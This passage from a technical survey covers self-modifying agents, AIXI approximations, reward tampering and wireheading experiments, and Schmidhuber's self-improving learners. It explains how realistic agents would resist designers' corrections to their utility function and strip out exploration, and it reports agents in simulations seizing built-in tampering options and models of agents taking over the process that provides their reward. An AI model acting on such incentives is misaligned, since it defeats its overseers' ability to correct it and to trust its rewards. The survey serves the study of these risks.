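Keeping the goal is worth $0.6+9\times0.6=6$ in every row. A hedonistic agent scores the change with the new function, which gives $1+9\times1=10$, so it accepts the change. An ignorant agent uses its original function and assumes it will keep playing well, so both choices seem worth 6 and it is indifferent. A realistic agent also uses its original function but foresees the careless play, so it values the change at $0.6+9\times0.1=1.5$ and rejects it.

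Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not, so it may do either and can harm itself by accident. A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will only adopt policies that are also optimal by its original goal, at least in the situations it reaches.

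"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" calls an agent ignorant if it doesn't anticipate how modifying itself would change its later actions, and says that agents designed as separate from their environment are typically ignorant. AIXI's equation fits that description because it assumes that the same maximisation will choose every later action. The Gödel machine is closer to what the paper calls a realistic agent, because its target theorem accounts for the effects of a rewrite and evaluates them with the present utility function. Steve Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems protect their goals holds only for agents that evaluate modifications in this way.

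If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning. An agent may also remove any random exploration its designers added, because random actions usually lower expected utility. This would undo the known remedies for AIXI's lack of exploration. The theorem also leaves open whether a realistic agent would interfere with the rewards it receives, which it could do without changing its utility function.

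### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it can fall short by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Their work is a worst-case mathematical analysis, not an experiment. They show that by step $t$ the expected loss of future value can be as large as

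$$\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The second term is the most value any agent could have, so an agent whose loss reaches it has lost everything. The first term comes from discounting, because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent looks ahead from step 1. An agent that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ at the start can therefore adopt a policy that leads to disaster, provided the disaster is far enough away.

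With $\gamma=0.99$, the most value an agent can have is 100. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500 and the full 100 after about 920. With heavier discounting, such as $\gamma=0.9$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the agent could lose all attainable value in fewer than 70 steps.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound, so the worst case is possible in principle. They do not claim that every agent with small errors would deteriorate this way. The total loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$ by the agent's original discounted standard. The growth matters if the agent's designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make planning manageable. The analysis assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way and that nobody outside can correct it.

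Other kinds of error do not grow with time. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs will not adopt a policy that it judges to be worse. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 2 of the possible 100 units of utility. Wrong beliefs can cause a much larger loss. If the agent's probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step, the bound on the loss is 99.5 from the beginning, and in the worst case the agent loses at least half of that.

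MC-AIXI makes both kinds of error, because it runs a limited number of simulations and its context trees cannot represent every environment. But the theorem does not directly apply to MC-AIXI, because it covers agents that take their own future modifications into account, and MC-AIXI's planner does not.

### The whisky-and-gold task

In these models the agent knows what each modification will do, but Leike and colleagues built a small test in which it has to learn the effects. The agent walks across a grid to a piece of gold, which is worth 50 points and ends the episode. Each step costs 1 point. A flask of whisky on the way gives 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that are random, to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky. It should walk around the flask, because a drunk agent takes much longer to reach the gold.

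Leike and colleagues tested two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning agent published in 2017. Neither is an approximation of AIXI. Both estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and they differ in the target they use to update it:

$$\text{DQN: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The DQN version uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a different one, while the Sarsa version uses the value of the action $a'$ that the agent takes.

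Before drinking, both versions made 20% of their moves at random. After a million training steps, the DQN version drank the whisky and earned less reward, while the Sarsa version had learned to avoid it. The DQN version valued the whisky as if the agent could then walk straight to the gold, but the Sarsa version's estimates included the random wandering that followed. Leike and colleagues also report that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if each update uses the rewards from three consecutive steps instead of one, because those rewards reflect some of the agent's actual behaviour. They left out a third learner, A2C, because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

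The DQN version makes the same mistake as an ignorant agent, and the $\max$ in its target has the same role as the $\max$ operators in AIXI's equation. MC-AIXI would therefore probably drink the whisky too if its history recorded the random moves as its own actions. If the history instead recorded the moves MC-AIXI chose before random ones replaced them, the whisky would seem to make the environment unreliable, and MC-AIXI could learn to avoid it. Nobody appears to have run this test.

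A later version of the whisky task would suit an AIXI approximation. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the whisky replaces 90% of the actions that the agent's policy selects with random ones, rather than changing a setting inside the agent, so the task also works for agents that have no exploration rate. The grid is smaller, at four cells by two, and the random moves tend to lead away from the gold.

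Both versions are limited tests of self-modification. The agent has only one change available and cannot design its own. Every episode also starts with a sober agent, so the agent can make the mistake many times and still learn from it.

### Language models on the same task

In 2026, researchers tried the task on large language models. The results are relevant to whether an agent can learn from experience to avoid damage, although these models are not AIXI approximations either.

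*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions described the whisky only as an item worth 5 points and did not mention random moves. Each model planned its whole route at once, and in some conditions it could revise a written list of rules after every three episodes. It had no other memory between episodes.

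With fixed instructions, both models walked into the whisky every time and typically scored 1 point. Asking them to reason step by step did not help. When they could review their routes and rewards and rewrite their rules, both learned to go around the whisky and typically scored 44. Explicit danger warnings led to the same score, so on this task the drop in reward was enough for the models to learn to avoid the whisky.

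This supports the defense of AIXI, but only for damage an agent can recover from. The whisky disrupted the agent's moves within an episode but left the language model unchanged, so the model was working as well as before when it reviewed its failures.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models that had no practice on the task. The models saw the grid as text and chose one move at a time, without being told the goal. Their average scores were 43.8 for GPT-4.1-mini, 47.9 for GPT-5-mini, 45.1 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct and 44.2 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum at about 45 and describe the task as nearly solved.

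GPT-5-mini's average score of 47.9 casts doubt on that reading. The stated maximum is only an estimate, but the score is hard to explain unless the model often collected the 5 points for the whisky. If it had then lost control of nine moves in ten, it would rarely have reached the gold fast enough to average that much. The whisky may therefore have had no effect on its moves.

Çağatan and Zhao do not say whether they applied the random moves to the language models. On PyPI, an index of Python packages, the description of one version of the software mentions a wrapper that overwrites human players' moves after they drink. This suggests that for other players, the agent's own code has to produce the random moves. A language model has no exploration rate to raise. If nobody added random moves for the models, drinking the whisky was harmless, and the scores show only that the models could find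 their way to the gold.

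## Did AIXI-style agents tamper with their rewards?

AIXI-style agents tampered with their rewards in simulations where researchers had built in an easy way to do it. These agents also seem to have been able to predict correctly what tampering would do before they tried it. There appears to be no published case of an AIXI approximation finding a way to tamper that its designers had not built in.

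Researchers often call reward tampering "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s that stimulated rodents' brains through electrodes. The argument that AIXI would tamper with its rewards is older than any of the simulations, and the assumptions behind that argument determine what the simulations can show.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau made the argument precise in 2011 with the delusion box, an imaginary device that every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes both a move in the world and a short program that the box runs on the next observation. The agent can therefore show itself anything, including the maximum reward.

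They considered four agents that all plan as AIXI does but have different aims. The reward-seeking agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, and it would program the box to report 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it could earn without using the box. Using the box is then worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

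$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and about 91% sure if it earns 0.9.

These thresholds are cautious because they assume the agent must commit to either the box or honest work for every step. An agent that can try the box once and then go back to work needs only the lower threshold from the untried-lever example. If honest work earns 0.5 per step and the horizon is six steps, that threshold is one in seven.

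The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If the box could produce those observations in three steps, while reaching the goal would take eight, the agent would prefer the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-8}$, or about 3%. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it would make the box output an easily predicted sequence.

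Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box all the time. It gains when an observation rules out possible environments, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their suggestion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence seems too generous, because its utility closely resembles that of the Square agent, which stayed beside a source of noise in Aslanides's maze.

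The box also weakens Hutter's argument that a robot that hacked its rewards would die. The reward-seeking agent can replace only the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still see threats and respond to them. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's design, which requires proof before any self-modification, would not stop an agent from using the box, and its usual utility function also adds up the rewards it receives.

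### Does the agent's model include the box?

Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments", and Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these are written formally but are not complete proofs. The arguments also depend on $P$ being high enough. The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts, so Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make $P$ that high.

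This is a strong assumption because AIXI can stop exploring too early. An agent that never sends the box a useful program gets no direct evidence that the box exists.

AIXI's model class includes the box if the box and the rest of the environment are computable. The agent needs only a program in which certain actions are followed by a reward of 1, not a concept of a sensor or of cheating. A smaller model class may contain no such program. In one of Aslanides's maze models, for example, each tile is empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so the model cannot represent a tile that changes the rewards everywhere else.

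An agent might also suspect that tampering would work without having tried it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives the example of an operator in Oxford who enters the agent's reward at a keyboard. One world model predicts that the reward will equal whatever number someone enters, while another predicts that it will reflect how satisfied the operator is. Both models fit the evidence as long as the operator enters honest scores. A Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to test which model is right, because it could then plan accordingly.

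The paper's proposed remedy is an agent that values each action by the most pessimistic of its plausible models. Such an agent would expect little from taking over the keyboard, because one of those models predicts that doing so would displease the operator and earn a low reward.

This is how an agent could plausibly get from ordinary experience to tampering with its rewards. But its model class would have to represent people and keyboards, and the context trees and maze models used in AIXI approximations are far too limited for that.

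### The blue tile

John Aslanides built the first running version of the problem in his simulator, *AIXIjs*. The world was a maze like those in his exploration experiments, with a hidden dispenser that gave a reward of 100, but it also had one blue tile. If the agent stepped on that tile, the simulator replaced the reward in every later observation with the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely, about $10^{16}$.

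The AIXI-style agent planned six steps ahead with ρUCT. It first searched for the dispenser, but once the blue tile was within six steps, it went straight to the tile. After that, every action earned the maximum reward, and the agent stopped working on its original task. Aslanides presents this as a demonstration and doesn't report the number of runs.

The agent took a direct route to the blue tile even though it could not sense the tile from a distance. This suggests that its model already predicted the tile's effect on its reward, which fits the maze model in which only the dispenser's location was unknown. If the experiment used that model, every hypothesis included the blue tile and its effect from the start.

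The reward from tampering was also far larger than the reward from the dispenser. Even if the tile had only one chance in ten trillion of working, its expected reward for a single step would be about 1,000, while the dispenser could give at most 600 over six steps. The demonstration therefore can't show how the agent would act if tampering were uncertain or only slightly better than earning reward without tampering.

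### Four ways to tamper in a maze

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) extended this experiment in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They call an agent partially embedded if it can affect some of its own parts, such as its observations, rewards or beliefs. They drew diagrams of how these parts affect one another and used the diagrams to predict which parts an agent would have an incentive to change.

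The predictions depend on how the designer calculates the reward. An agent can increase its reward by faking its observations if the reward depends on them, but not if it depends directly on the true state of the world. For example, a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can avoid the loss by shutting off its camera.

Hibbard had proposed basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead, because a robot that closed its eyes would not conclude that the dirt was gone. Majha and colleagues reply that a robot able to edit its own memory might then change its stored beliefs or the routine that updates them.

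They tested four kinds of tampering, each with its own version of the blue tile, but did not test tampering with beliefs:

- Aslanides's original tile replaced the reward signal.
- Another tile changed the reward function so that every state gave the maximum reward.
- A third replaced the agent's observations so that it always seemed to be surrounded by reward.
- The last changed the observation function, so that every location appeared to contain a dispenser.

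The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 20×20 tiles. The agents planned with Monte Carlo tree search and knew the contents of every cell except the dispenser's location. They sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, but took it consistently when the planning horizon was long enough. Majha and colleagues do not report how many runs there were, how often the agents missed the opportunity or how long the horizon had to be.

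The runs in which the agent did not tamper are more informative, because they show that an agent can have a reason to tamper and a model that covers the tampering, and still not do it. The runs in which it did tamper add less evidence than four separate experiments might suggest, because all four versions required the planner to find the same plan of stepping on the blue tile and then collecting the maximum reward.

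The diagrams also predict that some agents will leave their observations alone. A harder test would have been to add a tile that changed what the agent saw but not its reward, which the agent should have had no incentive to use. Majha and colleagues report no such experiment. They also acknowledge that their definition of wireheading may include desirable changes, such as an agent improving how it collects observations.

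### Reward as evidence about the true goal

An agent that values the state of the world directly, such as the position on a chessboard, has no reason to fake a reward signal, but its designers must specify exactly what it should value. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a design meant to keep the convenience of rewards without the incentive to fake them. The agent starts with several possible utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about which one is true.

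This change alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 and one-third sure that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to always read 1. It will become certain that losing is good when it sees a reward of 1 in a lost position, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, the agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

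Under their restriction, the agent may take an action only if two predictions match in every state the action might lead to. The first, $B(r\mid s)$, is the probability that the sensor will report reward $r$ in state $s$. The second, $C(r\mid s)$, is the probability, according to the agent's current beliefs, that the true utility function gives $s$ the value $r$.

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this check, because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it one-third. Losing with an honest sensor passes, but its expected value is $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

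Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the value of an action $a$ becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

where $C(u)$ is the agent's present belief that $u$ is the true utility function. The reported reward $r$ no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. It can still learn from rewards, but it cannot choose an action in order to make the evidence favour an easier goal.

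They also tested the idea in a small program with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. The sensor could report each reward accurately, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report +3. The agent had ten candidate utility functions and knew the effect of each sensor setting. It made only one choice, among the 20 states, so it did not need a tree search.

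The ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported +3. The restricted agent chose only among states that passed the check, and under most parameter settings the sensor was accurate in all of those states. Everitt and Hutter do not report how many runs or settings they tried.

The restricted agent depended on its designers to select two states as honest, from which it worked out its beliefs about the utility functions. The theorem also covers only a single action and reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem. Harmless tampering can also pass the check. For example, in the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 would report exactly what the agent expected.

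A more serious problem arises if one of the candidate utility functions values the reported reward itself. Every observation fits such a function, whether or not the agent has tampered, so no evidence can rule it out. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* applies similar reasoning to an idealised advanced agent. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied its designers, which gives it an incentive to take over the process that provides the reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest that utility functions that value the reported reward may start with too little weight to matter, but do not show that they would.

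### A supplied option and a discovered one

In all these experiments, the researchers built a way to tamper with rewards into the environment. Everitt and Hutter's agents also had models that included the effects of tampering, and the agents in the mazes almost certainly did too. The results confirm that the mathematics describes the programs, since an agent that maximises its reported reward picks the option with the highest reported reward. They don't show that an agent would discover tampering unaided.

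To tamper with its reward signal, an agent would need to find actions that affect it, learn a model that predicts this effect, and plan far enough ahead to use it. The maze experiments tested only the planning, and Everitt and Hutter's program tested none of these steps.

One defence of the experiments is that Ring and Orseau's conclusion applies only to an agent that already considers the box likely, and a demonstration with a known blue tile tests exactly that case. Another is that an incentive can be worth identifying before any agent can discover how to act on it.

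This is fair to Ring and Orseau, but it means the experiments add little, because few people would doubt that a reward maximiser prefers $10^{16}$ to 100. It also doesn't support Yudkowsky's broader expectation that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (David Demitri Africa and Hans Ethan Ting, 2025) still described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited.

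Experiments with other kinds of agent come closer to testing whether agents discover reward tampering on their own. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which agents learn by trial and error and don't start with a model of their world. The agents received a limited reward for relieving internal needs. In both of the paper's tasks, they learned to end their episodes with those needs relieved and the task unsolved.

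The researchers had still built in the shortcut, but the agents had to learn its value from experience. The agents tampered even though solving the task would have earned the most reward at every setting the researchers checked. Ring and Orseau's argument concerns agents that tamper because it is optimal, so it would not have predicted this result.

### Did MC-AIXI find an exploit of its own?

MC-AIXI was in some ways better placed than the agents in the mazes to discover how to tamper with its rewards. Its context trees started with no information about the tasks, and it took many random actions, which could have revealed an unexpected source of reward.

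However, there appears to be no report of it finding an unplanned exploit. On the eight tasks with a known best score, an exploit that earned more reward than honest play could should have pushed its score past that maximum, and none of its scores was clearly higher. In biased rock-paper-scissors it exploited its opponent's habit of repeating rock, but the designers had built in that weakness for it to find. Pacman has no known best score, so the results there can't rule out an exploit, but the behaviour Veness and colleagues describe is ordinary play.

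The agent had little opportunity to tamper with its rewards in the benchmarks. Its actions were moves in simple games, and none was meant to affect how the program calculated rewards, so it could have tampered only if a bug in one of the games let a move change that calculation.

A maze with a blue tile would be a better test if the agent had to learn the tile's effect through context tree weighting instead of being given a model that already includes it. Nobody appears to have run that experiment. Aslanides had started adding context tree weighting to his simulator but listed it as unfinished.

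## What did self-modifying learners do before language models?

Long before language models could write the changes, researchers built learners that changed their own programs or learning rules. These systems solved mazes, learned algebraic functions and found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues designed most of them. Unlike the Gödel machine, they accepted changes without first proving them useful. They often improved by a large factor, but few of the experiments separated the benefit of self-modification from that of ordinary learning or of practice on easier tasks.

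### A rule for keeping and undoing changes

The success-story algorithm, which dates from the mid-1990s, decides which of a learner's past changes should stay. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner whose policy is a table of probabilities for choosing instructions. Some of the learner's actions change that table. Before each change, the system saves the old values so that it can restore them. At certain checkpoints, it undoes recent changes until the remaining ones satisfy

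$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2}<\cdots$$

Here $R(t)$ is the total reward up to the present time $t$, and $t_1,t_2,\ldots$ are the times when the surviving changes began, oldest first. The average reward per step since the oldest change must be higher than the average over the learner's whole life, and the average since each later change must be higher than the average since the change before it.

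Suppose a learner has earned 10 points by step 100, when it makes change A, and 30 points by step 200, when it makes change B. At step 300 it has 70 points. It has earned 0.23 points per step over its whole life, 0.30 since A and 0.40 since B, so the algorithm keeps both changes. Rewards then become scarce, and at the next check, at step 500, the learner has only 74 points. The rate since B is about 0.147, which is below the rate of 0.16 since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because 0.16 is above the lifetime rate of 0.148.

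The clock never restarts, and it keeps running while the learner works out a change, so a slow learning method has to produce enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. An early change gets credit for all the reward that follows, including reward produced by later changes. The rule can therefore favour changes that make later learning easier, without a separate mechanism for learning how to learn.

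The drawback is that the learner must judge each change from a single life. In the example, B may have been harmless, and the tasks may have become harder after step 300. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this and treat a surviving change as useful only until the next check. They do not claim that the algorithm finds the best policy or improves at any particular speed.

### Seven goals in a maze

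In the maze experiments, the learner used Levin search to find programs that would take it to a goal. Like the Gödel machine's proof searcher, Levin search gives each program running time in proportion to its probability.

Schmidhuber and colleagues made the search adaptive. Whenever a program reached a goal, the system raised the probability of each instruction at the position where the program had used it. With nine possible instructions, each starts with a probability of about 0.11. At a learning rate of 0.2, one success raises the probability of the instruction used to about 0.29.

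The maze measured 23×23 squares and had seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The agent could sense only whether the squares ahead and to either side were free. It had to find goals 1 to 4 ten times, then goals 1 to 5, 1 to 6 and 1 to 7, ten times each. In one condition, the probabilities went back to their starting values whenever the set of goals changed, and in the other the learner kept them. The table gives the number of moves and turns in the whole experiment.

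| Method | Probabilities reset for each set | Probabilities kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive search alone | 1,670,000 | 1,820,000 |
| Adaptive search with the success-story algorithm | 1,050,000 | 873,000 |

Carrying experience over to a new set of goals worked better than starting afresh when the algorithm used the undo rule, but slightly worse when it didn't. The move from goal 5 to goal 6 shows why. The simplest solution to goal 5 ended with an instruction to walk until blocked and turn right, and success made the algorithm very likely to choose that instruction again. Goal 6 needed a jump back to an earlier instruction in its place. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes from goal 5, which made jumps more likely again and sped up the search.

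The undo rule also made the learning rate less important. With the rule, the learner solved every task in acceptable time at all 95 rates Schmidhuber and colleagues tried. When the learner kept its probabilities without the rule, only low rates worked. At the end of that condition, 63 changes survived with the rule and 996 without it.

The comparison therefore isolates the benefit of undoing changes, although each method used the learning rate that suited it best on these same tasks, and the version with the undo rule also had a little random noise that helped it. The comparison does not isolate self-modification in the stronger sense, because the procedure that changed the probabilities was fixed, and the programs that walked through the maze could not alter it.

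In a separate comparison, plain Levin search, which never adjusts the probabilities, needed about 39 million steps to find every goal in the four sets once, while the best adaptive version needed 671,000.

### Changing how it changes

Another version, called incremental self-improvement, put the learning procedure inside the policy. In one experiment, the learner picked each instruction from its own table of probabilities. Of the seven instructions, four did arithmetic or copied numbers, one jumped back to the start of the program, one raised a chosen probability in the table by 15%, and one ended a series of such changes. The learner could therefore become more likely to modify itself, or to do so in a particular way. It could also delay the next check by the success-story algorithm. The instructions, the 15% step and the undo rule were fixed.

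The learner had to compute five functions of random inputs, starting with $x+y$ and ending with $(x+y-z)^8$. Harder functions gradually replaced easier ones as its performance improved. After about 100 million trials, it computed the hardest function almost perfectly, using two subtractions followed by three squarings. It kept only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials for the hardest function, a billion times as many as the learner needed. This comparison does not measure what self-modification contributed, because the learner had already practised on four easier functions and random search would have had no such practice. A fairer baseline would have the same practice but a fixed learning rule.

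They also recorded how often the learner used the instruction that raises probabilities. Its use increased sharply early on and fell near the end, which they interpret as the system learning that little remained to be learned. The fall can be explained more simply, because by then the learner was almost always running the same short program. That program contained only arithmetic and a jump back to the start, so other instructions had little chance of coming up. The early increase is more suggestive, but they say the plot gives only a "vague idea" of what was happening.

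Two further experiments put several learners in one world. In the first, two agents had to find two keys and open two doors in a space of 600×500 pixels before either could reach the goal. The agent that touched the goal received 5 points and the other received 3. At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial length had fallen by a factor of 60 (mean of four simulations). Several variants of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, could not solve the task.

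In the second experiment, three agents chased one another, and each gained a point for catching its prey and lost one for being caught. Each agent's task became harder as the others improved, but the number of surviving changes tended to grow for all three. The results show that the undo rule can work when other learners keep changing the environment, but not whether an agent that could alter its own learning procedure did better than one with the same instructions and a fixed procedure.

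### A later comparison with deep learning

Two decades later, *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) compared incremental self-improvement with a stronger baseline, a deep recurrent Q-network, which learns the value of each action and keeps a memory of earlier observations. The test used ten easy and ten difficult mazes of 13×13 squares. An agent returned to a starting position only when it reached the goal, so it could spend thousands of steps in the wrong corridor without any feedback.

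On the easy mazes, the deep network finished at nearly 70% of the best possible reward rate and the 1990s design at just over 30%. On the difficult mazes, the deep network reached about 40% and the 1990s design 2% to 2.5%. The 1990s design learned a general sense of direction but could not recognise its location. The deep network also used much more computation. Its runs on the difficult mazes took 40 to 50 days each, compared with 20 to 60 hours for most runs of the self-modifying designs.

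The researchers then gave a self-modifying policy access to a deep network and let it decide when to use the network and how much to explore at random. The combined system finished at 40% to 50% on the difficult mazes and got stuck less often than the network alone. It tended to rely on the network near the goal, where the advice was good, and to use it less in misleading corridors. But its reward over the whole run was not significantly different from the network's alone. The researchers also did not test a fixed rule for ignoring the network when it was unreliable, which might have given a similar benefit.

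### Reusing old programs without losing them

Schmidhuber later criticised his group's adaptive search for changing probabilities arbitrarily. Making one task's solution more likely makes other programs less likely, and the next task may need one of those. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) presents a method, OOPS, that stores solutions instead. The method first appeared in 2002.

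OOPS works through a series of tasks and keeps every successful program in memory that nothing can overwrite. For each new task, it divides its search time equally:

- Half goes to programs that begin with the most recent successful program. OOPS tests them only on the new task.
- The other half goes to fresh programs. If the aim is one program that solves the whole series, OOPS tests these on every task so far.

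When OOPS extends an old program, it does not need to retest it on tasks the old program already solved. OOPS adds an instruction only when the program has run to the end of its code and needs another. On the solved tasks, the old program finishes before that point, so an added instruction cannot affect those runs. Fresh programs can also call stored programs, or copy and edit them.

Within each half, a program receives time in proportion to its probability. Suppose a fresh solution has a probability of one in a billion and a solution that extends the old program has a probability of one in a million. If both take 1,000 steps to run, the search needs about $10^{12}$ steps to find the fresh one and about $10^9$ to find the extension, so reuse makes the search a thousand times faster. If the old program is useless, giving it half the time only doubles the search time. Schmidhuber puts the total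 slowdown at a factor of about eight, compared with an ideal search that never gives a program more than its share.

As OOPS stores more solutions, it needs longer programs to locate and edit the useful parts. Schmidhuber expected that much of what OOPS learned would be about how to use its own earlier code.

### Thirty disks

The main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate every move.

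After a week on a personal computer, OOPS had not solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks, which were to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos for each $n$ from 1 to 30. It solved the first five by adding more and more instructions to a clumsy program. While working on the sixth, it found a short recursive program that handled every $n$, and the remaining 24 tasks took about 20 milliseconds. All 30 tasks together took roughly a third of a day.

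OOPS then returned to the Towers of Hanoi. It solved the one-disk puzzle in under a millisecond, but needed more than a day to find a program that also worked for two disks. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle for three disks and also worked for any other number. The whole series of 60 tasks took four days.

In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber called OOPS the first general system to learn a universal solver for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Earlier learning programs had managed up to five disks, and conventional planning programs tended to fail above 15. But those planners searched through sequences of moves, which become extremely long, whereas OOPS searched for a program that produces the moves. Much of its advantage over the planners came from this difference and did not depend on self-modification.

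### What changing the search contributed

OOPS could also change its search while building a program, because a program's first instructions could alter the probabilities of later ones. The first three instructions of the Hanoi program did this. They produced the number 2 and used it to select the second stored program, which was the solver for the ones and twos. They then raised the probability of every instruction in that solver. Several of those instructions define and call functions, which a recursive solution must do. The Hanoi program's other seven instructions solved the puzzle.

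Schmidhuber calculated that the complete program had a probability of about $9.3\times10^{-11}$. Without the three opening instructions, the seven that solve the puzzle would have had a probability of about $4.5\times10^{-14}$, so the longer program was about 2,000 times as likely. He estimates that this made the search, which would otherwise have taken several years, about 1,000 times faster.

This calculation comes closer than the function-learning experiment to isolating the value of self-modification, but it covers only one successful program. Schmidhuber does not report a run with the same practice tasks but without the ability to change probabilities. The failed week-long run had neither, and a week is too short to test a prediction of several years.

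The self-modification was also narrow. Schmidhuber supplied the instruction that raises the probabilities of a stored program and made it more likely from the start. He also supplied easily reached instructions for moving a disk and swapping the roles of the pegs. The learned change affected only the rest of one program. The equal division of search time, the protected store and the rule for allotting running time never changed.

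### Invented tasks and self-changing networks

OOPS depended on someone choosing a helpful series of tasks. PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, makes that choice part of the search. It looks for a new task that the current solver cannot do, together with a change to the solver, and accepts the pair only if the changed solver can do the new task and all the earlier ones.

Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2012 and 2013, with a recurrent neural network as the solver. The system could change the network's weights but not the test for accepting a new task. It built up a collection of self-invented tasks, including pattern classification, and often reused parts of earlier solutions. The collection's growth is weak evidence of general ability, because the acceptance test ensures that it can only get larger, whether or not the tasks are useful. Measuring the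 benefit would require tasks from outside the system and a comparison with an ordinarily trained network.

Self-referential neural networks make changes much more often. In most networks, training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during use. In 2022, Kazuki Irie and colleagues tested a network whose weight matrix changes with every input. The matrix produces both its ordinary output and the information needed for its own update, including the update's size. All its entries can change, so the matrix can also alter how it makes later updates. However, the form of the update is fixed, and ordinary gradient descent sets the starting weights.

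Irie and colleagues tested this network on learning new image classes from a few examples and on a set of computer-generated games. They reported that it performed competitively with other networks. The result shows that a network can modify all of its weights during use and still learn well, but it doesn't show that self-modification gives an advantage.

Also in 2022, Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove the outer training procedure. Their networks changed their own weights, and a fixed rule gave more computing time to versions that earned more reward. The networks learned to solve simple control tasks and bandit problems, in which an agent must find which of several options gives the most reward. No gradient method trained them to learn, but a rule they could not change still selected which self-modifications survived.

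## What did coding agents gain by rewriting their own code?

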